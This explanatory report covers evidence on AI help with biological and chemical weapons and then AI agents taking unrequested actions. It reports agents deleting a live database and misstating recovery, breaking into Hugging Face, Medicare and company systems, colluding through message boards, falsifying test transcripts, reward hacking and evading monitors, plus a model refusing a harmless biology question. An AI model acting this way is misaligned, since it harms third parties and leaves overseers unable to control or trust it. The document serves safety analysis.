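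Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on a virology test. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them on questions in their own specialities. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it considered the test saturated because even its previous model had beaten the experts. Until then, a low score had been an easy way to show that a model was safe, but a high score is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether a person could use the model's answers.

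Anthropic ran a trial to measure how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude wrote notably better plans, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

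With groups this small, one or two unusually able participants can change the average a lot. A better plan may also still not work. After a similar trial of an earlier model, Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good answers from AI models lead to good laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The researchers registered their plan before the trial began, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

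The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They received goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block content about dangerous biology.

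The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The partial results look better for the models. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among those who attended nearly every session, but this was one of many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success at a typical task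 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with access to models came to think less of them, while those without access grew more convinced that this put them at a disadvantage.

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had found a similar result on a smaller scale. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the pilot, in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a harmless test protein. Some had an AI reasoning model and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The group with AI did somewhat better, but with ten participants the difference could easily have been due to chance.

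### What the null result can exclude

The models may still have helped, even though 5.2% of the group with a model succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true success rate was 6.6%, the true rate with a model could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

That rules out what many people had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Afterwards the forecasters slightly lowered their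 estimates of the risk of a large outbreak caused by people.

The trial can't rule out a smaller effect that might still matter. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, roughly a quarter of the time. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reasonably concludes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the result gives some confidence that the effect wasn't large.

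Nine people with almost no experience completed all three tasks in eight weeks, five of them without any AI. But they were still far from making a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems that required no laboratory work, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several frontier models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and a little over 17% with the models, about a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues report that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63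 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts without models scored 31.0%. Experts without models outscored novices with models on only one of the four tests that had expert scores.

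Novices with AI models did no better on one long virology problem than novices without them. They scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. All the participants received the scientific paper on which the problem was based. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search the literature, something models do well.

These results are also limited because the virology scores describe how ten people did on many questions, and another ten might have done rather differently. Those ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and did most of the question-and-answer tests, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical training and mostly did one programming task each.

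The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Many novices apparently didn't know when to trust a correct answer. Novices who trusted the models more would have done better on these tests, but in a laboratory that trust could also lead them to act on the models' mistakes.

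### Why the results seem to clash

The two 2026 trials measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, so a novice who solved one problem in six showed a gain. For their main measure, Hong and colleagues counted only people who completed three multi-step tasks in a row. Someone with an 80% chance of getting each of ten steps right has only an 11% chance of getting all ten right (0.8^10). A tool can therefore improve every answer while few people complete the whole task.

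Expert-level tests also overstate how much a model will help a novice. Specialists write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner whose cell culture is dying may not know which details matter, and 40% of the participants with access to models in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, had already asked whether companies' tests measure the danger they are meant to.

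*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND, found a different cause for the laboratory result, which many people had taken as proof that tacit knowledge was the barrier. The analysis examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before starting the laboratory work for that task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method, which they could do entirely at a computer.

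Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 60 people with AI models who requested materials had chosen correctly. Twelve of those 56 succeeded, which suggested that only 21% could do the practical work. But many had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 60 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the practical step was 41%. More than half of the 60 failed because they chose the wrong pieces or method, and a better model could have advised them correctly.

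We can't know how the other 31 would have done with good advice, so 41% is an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This makes the laboratory trial weaker evidence about today's models, but someone would have to repeat it to find out how large the effect would be now.

### Newer models and more experienced users

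Models have improved quickly at the computer work. In June 2026, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing pieces of DNA and getting orders past DNA-synthesis screening. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. Liu and colleagues also ran code from one of OpenAI's smaller models on a real robot, which assembled the DNA correctly. Having a robot do the pipetting reduces the manual skill a user needs, but the user must still have access to one.

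AI models' judgement about experiments seems to lag behind their knowledge. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real research projects, up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely picked the right next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. A one-sentence hint often brought out what the models already knew, so a user with some training might get much more from them than a beginner would.

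The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Nobody in the large laboratory trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs wrote significantly better plans with a model than without one, though the graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

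The few worrying cases that have become public also involve trained people. The physician Gounder (2026) recounts in *Anthropic report* that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The same research can have a legitimate purpose, so the cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. But they do suggest that trials of undergraduates leave out the users who matter most.

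Anthropic's assessments of its own models have become less reassuring. In June 2026, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, though it was somewhat uncertain.

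Researchers have used a model trained on genetic sequences to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Some news reports suggest, on the basis of this work, that AI has created new viruses. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) argues that the designs are too close to a virus in the model's training data to be called novel, but would still like such research to stop before it succeeds.

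### Chemical weapons

There is much less evidence about chemical weapons. None of the trials above asked anyone to make a toxic chemical or a harmless substitute for one. Most of the published experiments behind companies' reports on "chemical and biological" risk are about biology.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, researchers took a model that helps find new medicines and steers away from toxic molecules, and changed it to favor them. In six hours it produced designs for 40,000 toxic molecules, a figure that MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons") repeated in September 2026. But the researchers only predicted how toxic the molecules would be and didn't make any of them. A criminal also doesn't need a new poison, because existing ones are deadly enough and their formulas are public. The hard part is making one without dying or attracting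 attention.

Results about biological weapons don't automatically apply to chemical weapons. A virus copies itself, so a small amount can start an epidemic, while a chemical attack harms only the people the poison reaches. An attacker who wants to kill many people therefore needs a lot of poison, so materials and equipment matter more and advice perhaps matters less. But chemical weapons have been easier for terrorists to make than biological ones.

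### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had a lot of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. Danzig and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly from interviews with imprisoned members.

The cult's biological programme is not known to have harmed anyone. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria from a rooftop in Tokyo, but the strain it had grown was one used to vaccinate animals, which does not cause serious disease. Its attempts to use a bacterial toxin also failed. The man in charge had trained as a virologist and had little experience with the bacteria he was trying to grow.

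The cult was more successful with sarin, a nerve agent. It killed several people in Matsumoto in 1994, and in March 1995 it killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands more on the Tokyo subway. Production problems still limited the damage. Aum had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked properly. The cult expected a police raid and hurried to make a small, impure batch, which its members released crudely.

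Aum's money and its members' degrees were not enough, because the cult lacked experience, had to work in secret, and ran out of time. A frontier model might have warned its biologist that his strain was harmless, but it could not have repaired the plant or kept the police away. The case gives some support to both sides of the debate over how much AI helps, because bad information caused only some of Aum's failures.

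### The case for acting before there is proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological or chemical weapons. It had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections. Other developers made similar decisions that year.

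The main argument for building safeguards before a trial proves the danger is that trials take too long. In METR's article, a co-author of the laboratory trial reports that a team of four worked on it for more than a year, during which developers launched four new frontier models. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so if they wait for a trial, the dangerous model will already be in use. Safeguards also take months to build. METR recommends that companies develop safeguards before they need them and that researchers run large trials about twice a year.

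Cost is a poor reason not to run more trials. This trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate for one of the leading written biology tests.

On 4 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for laws requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and keep records of those orders. The letter's central claim, quoted in The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*, is that there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter.

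Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in Fortune that the AI executives wanted protection from a threat their own technology had helped to create. Both of their demands would bind DNA suppliers, not AI developers. That doesn't make the proposal bad, and the suppliers who signed evidently wanted common rules. But the letter is better evidence of what AI companies fear than of how much legal restriction they would accept.

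### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics answer that a lack of information hinders attackers less than a lack of materials, practical skill or the will to kill large numbers of people, none of which a chatbot provides. MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists consider present measures sufficient. The laboratory trial supports the sceptics' case, because about 94% of participants failed even though they were given a laboratory and every ingredient.

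The argument about materials is strong when the attacker is a lone amateur. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on an analysis that found that cutting off information and materials might stop such a person. A state can usually get both, so other countries have to deter it. A state also already has experts, so it probably gains less from a model's advice than a small group does.

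The argument about skill has weakened since 2025. Bad advice from the models explained part of what looked like a lack of practical skill in the trial, and the advice has improved. The trial also involved only eight weeks of part-time work, while a determined person could keep practising for a year.

Very few people want to cause a mass killing, but the risk also depends on how many people could carry one out. Suppose that one person in a million has the intent. If 10,000 people have the ability, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI raises the number with the ability to 10 million, the expected number with both rises to 10. These figures are invented, and skilled people may be more or less inclined to violence than others. But the example shows that even if a tool leaves most novices unable to build a weapon, it could be dangerous if it gives that ability to enough people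 who almost have it already.

Nobody has shown that AI enables a novice to make a working biological weapon, as sceptics point out. That does not justify doing nothing, because the existing trials are too small and too old to rule out a moderate effect from current models.

### What safeguards and DNA screening can stop

Model safeguards mainly limit help with planning and advice about production. Anthropic's filters, called classifiers, block a narrow range of dangerous material. They are mainly meant to stop someone from getting help with a whole project. They are not meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic expects people to find new ways around the classifiers and pays outsiders to look for them.

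Zhang and colleagues concluded that safeguards hardly hindered their participants, and 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty in getting around them. This finding may make safeguards look weaker than they are. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections with Claude Opus 4, which only 11% of the participants used. Many of the questions were also about ordinary laboratory problems, which safeguards should allow.

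Stricter safeguards can also block legitimate science. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models a harmless question about processing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, and a molecular biologist scored the best two at 85%, ahead of the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. One question scored by one grader isn't enough to determine which model is best, but it does show that a refusal may inconvenience a scientist without keeping the information from anyone else.

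METR thinks releasing a model before a full trial may be tolerable if the developer can tighten its safeguards later. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Even perfect safeguards on every commercial service would only delay attackers until open-weight models became good enough to help them.

DNA-synthesis screening works at the acquisition stage, whichever AI model the attacker used. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies, and scientists can rebuild some viruses from it, so a dangerous order is a warning sign. Companies that screen compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and may check who the customer is. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that many suppliers in the United States already do this voluntarily. A buyer can still look for one that doesn't.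 The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) warned in a letter to the White House science office that some suppliers may not check customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders. Such records would help investigators trace a dangerous order that screening missed.

DNA screening can't stop someone who takes a pathogen from nature or a laboratory, and it doesn't protect against chemical weapons. AI may also make screening easier to evade. In Anthropic's tests in May 2025, models could design DNA that would assemble correctly or DNA that would escape screening, but never DNA that did both. A year later, the agents that Liu and colleagues tested evaded screening better than the median expert. A law that requires screening would therefore also have to require suppliers to keep improving it.

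## What have AI systems done that nobody asked them to do?

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents deleted a customer's database, broke into the systems of several companies and a government agency, and falsified parts of their own test records. Nobody had told them to do any of this. Most of the serious cases happened while developers were training or testing models without the safeguards that customers get. These cases are therefore better evidence of what agents can do than of what ordinary users should expect.

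### Four kinds of unrequested action

Careless damage is harm that doesn't help the agent do its task. One example is an outage in early July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's tests used an internal software service so heavily that it stopped working, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Overreach is when an AI system pursues its task in ways or places that nobody authorised. For example, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website to get more data.

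Cheating means earning credit for a task without doing the work. For example, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package, but the agent found a way to access the original package, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

Concealment means hiding what happened from whoever checks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the test transcripts they evaluated. In those transcripts, the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run.

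Overreach differs from cheating in that the user still gets what he asked for. An agent asked for statistics overreaches if it breaks into a website to get real ones, and cheats if it makes them up. A single incident can include all four kinds, as the one at Hugging Face did.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. According to his posts at the time, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin learned of the deletion by questioning the agent. It told him he could not recover the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

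Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said Replit would separate the database agents use during development from the one that holds live data. He also promised easier recovery from backups and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

The agent told Lemkin that it had deleted the data because it panicked. This widely quoted explanation is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command, because models learn such phrases from human writing. The false statement about recovery could have been concealment or another mistake.

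### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running a test called ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. Each task required an agent to exploit a software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string of text called the "flag". OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

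Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among these 198. Wijk and colleagues, who work for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face.

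The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data to a public page. Inside OpenAI's systems, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

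In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the effort went into looking for clues about how to fool a check that the agents expected the automatic scorer to make. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer contained no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

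Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems, but resumed when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board soon joined the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. It knew then that an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to the intrusion a day later. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message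 board or understand its importance. OpenAI says its monitoring system as of late August, which it had improved with hindsight, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. It locked away the research model, paused some training and began to monitor the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, but others dispute that reading.

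Outsiders could check only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment and say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had limited the inquiry to the attack on Hugging Face and had not let the investigators use the research model that did most of the damage.

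### The Medicare website

The Australian case is in one way more troubling, because OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, a task that had nothing to do with hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of official emails and messages to reconstruct what happened. On 19 June 2026 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

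The direct harm seems to have been small. The agent read parts of the website's program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or personal information. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

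The delay did more political damage. OpenAI found the breach by searching billions of past training and test runs, and had documented it internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the event. It sent the news to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

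On 28 September, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of it. OpenAI promised to strengthen safeguards, help with Australia's cyber defences, and work with the government on how developers should disclose such incidents.

### Four cases involving Claude

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that a wider search later found another case, from January 2026.

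In all four cases, Anthropic had asked the model to find a flag on a fictional company's network and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the model did have internet access, because Irregular, the evaluator that built the exercises, had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking passwords and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In its reasoning, it recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic later said that the model had also deleted records.

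Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it collected there to enter one of the company's databases.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the company had no connection with the exercise. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems.

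Anthropic's explanation changed over the following months. In July it described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had "believed" that everything it encountered was part of the simulation. It also cautiously noted that the newest model had behaved best. It later withdrew the claim about belief, which rested on what the models had written about themselves. It now attributes the cases to reasoning that favoured carrying on and to a willingness to risk harm for the sake of the task.

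Anthropic had tested its first explanation by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance the first time. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but the models may act differently on the real internet than in a simulation.

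Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Before resuming them, it added a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution and to monitor every run as it happens.

### Meta's disclosure

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cyber test, Reuters reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026). Meta said that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access through a configuration error, and that the model had then exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the victim's systems.

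Meta did not name the victim and first responded by investigating. Two days later Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company contained its models and who could authorise weakening their safeguards for a test.

Irregular built the tests in all four Claude cases and in the Meta case. These five cases therefore show that models from two developers will attack real systems when a test goes wrong in a particular way. They are much weaker evidence of how often tests go wrong across the industry.

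### Why an agent oversteps

An AI system can start taking unrequested actions when its task is impossible. In the earliest relevant event in OpenAI's technical report, as described by CyberScoop, a model in training received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that depended on files stored online, but the model had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The model kept looking for another way to get the files.

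Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and behavior that earns a reward becomes more likely. For example, an agent might be given 1,000 training tasks, 100 of which can't be done with the files provided, and get one point for each task the grader marks complete. A cautious agent completes 810 of the 900 possible tasks, reports that the other 100 are impossible, and scores 810. A second agent completes the same number of possible tasks, but when files are missing, it searches the network for someone else's password. In 40 of the 100 cases this gets it the files and it completes the task, so it scores 850. Because the grader checks only the finished work, training will make password theft more common, even though the developer never intended to reward it.

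A penalty may not solve the problem. Suppose using a stolen password earns the agent 0.4 points on average before any penalty, and the developer subtracts two points each time it catches an attempt. If the developer catches 30% of attempts, each one is worth 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2 points on average, and the cautious agent scores higher. But if the agent learns to cover its tracks so that the developer catches only 10%, each attempt is worth 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points, so the penalty combined with weak checking rewards concealment.

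The developer could instead give half a point for reporting that a task is impossible. That is more than the 0.4 points the agent gets from stealing, even if it is never caught. But unless the grader can tell which tasks are really impossible, the agent would also score higher by calling a solvable task impossible whenever it has less than a 50% chance of finishing it. OpenAI says its new graders reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, so a person or a program has to determine which tasks are broken.

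Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of whether such training has wider effects. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat, then put it into simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its test environment and attack both internal and outside systems. To satisfy a grader, it was also willing to give advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

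The experiment shows what a large amount of cheating can do, but not how much it contributed to the real cases. Ordinary training contains some of the same flaws. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments. But it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, which did not become more common as training went on.

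Vague instructions leave an agent to guess where its task ends. None of the prompts in the Claude cases specified which systems the model could attack. They included a statement that it had no internet access, but no instructions for what to do if it found a connection. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead, which remains clear even if someone has left a connection open. Better wording helps some models more than others. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns with hints that it had no authorisation.

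An agent's permissions determine how much damage a bad decision can do. Lemkin's agent needed a database to develop his application, but not permission to erase the live one. If it had worked on a copy, the same command would have delayed him by perhaps a few minutes.

Better checking could have caught many of these actions, but the companies often hadn't applied it to tests. OpenAI found that its model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the ExploitGym test when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. Monitors can also fail. Anthropic tried a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, on the transcripts of its first three cases, and it missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had written so often that it was in a simulation that the monitor concluded there was no real harm. The filters that directly block dangerous actions did catch the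 attack.

### How cheating spread among agents

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently when it can see what other agents do, as the agent that took "GO" as permission illustrates. Tests of individual agents miss this problem, and developers increasingly run agents in teams.

OpenAI traced the unauthorised messages partly to its own training. It trains some agents to delegate work to one another, and believes this behaviour spread to agents meant to work alone. Typically, one agent left a note in an outside system, often for its own later use. Other agents found the note and inferred that they could use the same system to work together. Serious cases became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

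Sharing discoveries can make cheating much easier for AI agents. Suppose that each agent has an independent 1% chance of finding a way to cheat. If 100 agents share what they find, there is about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one succeeds, and then all of them can cheat.

Some agents also took risks to help the group, with no benefit to their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that handed out hundreds of assignments and often told another agent to act as a recruiter. The recruiter persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. Some of these agents crashed or ended their own runs, but their experiments gave the others useful information about how to cheat. The agents' individual scores alone would have shown a few failed tasks and no sign of the wider effort.

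The agents sometimes restrained one another too. One suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and another told it not to without explicit consent. But OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. The company is building training tasks to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

In August, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices, Axios reported. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to see how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI says its security and alignment work came at significant cost and delayed its research. The company was responding to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities, so the delay doesn't show that Astra had misbehaved.

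More time for testing before release helps only if the tests cover the right behaviour. Anthropic admits that its tests had not revealed how severely Mythos 5 could misbehave. The company had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

Because the delay was costly, it is fairly good evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. We can't infer from it how often Astra would overstep in ordinary use.

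### Incidents without a denominator

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the companies whose models caused them. The companies choose what to search for and when to publish, and not all of them publish. The programmer Willison (2026) drew attention to three cases in which Google's Gemini had entered real companies' systems. Google had known about them since July but disclosed them only in September, when The Wall Street Journal asked. Google did not think disclosure was warranted, because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time after identifying the company as real.

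Counts of incidents are therefore always out of date. When Meta disclosed its incident in August, CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called it the third such case in recent weeks. The Medicare breach, the January case involving Claude and Google's three cases had already happened but were not yet public. A rise in reports may mean that agents are behaving worse, or only that companies have started looking for incidents.

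Anthropic's figures come closest to a rate. Its July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. After the fourth case, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and knew of 7 runs with break-ins, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts unrelated to hacking. Neither figure counts lesser oversteps, such as reading a file without permission.

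An office manager would want to know how often an agent deletes, sends or changes something without authorisation, per thousand tasks of the kind she gives it. No developer publishes that rate. Federal plans for incident reporting could reveal more serious cases, but a list of incidents would not include the number of tasks that went well, which is needed to calculate the rate.

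## Do unrequested actions show that humans could lose control of AI?

AI agents sometimes knowingly exceed their limits, keep trying when something blocks them, and hide what they have done. But there is no publicly known case of an agent that people could not stop. Whether these incidents are evidence that people could lose control depends on why the agents overstepped and whether fixes for today's agents would still work on much more capable ones.

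### Engineering faults or early warnings

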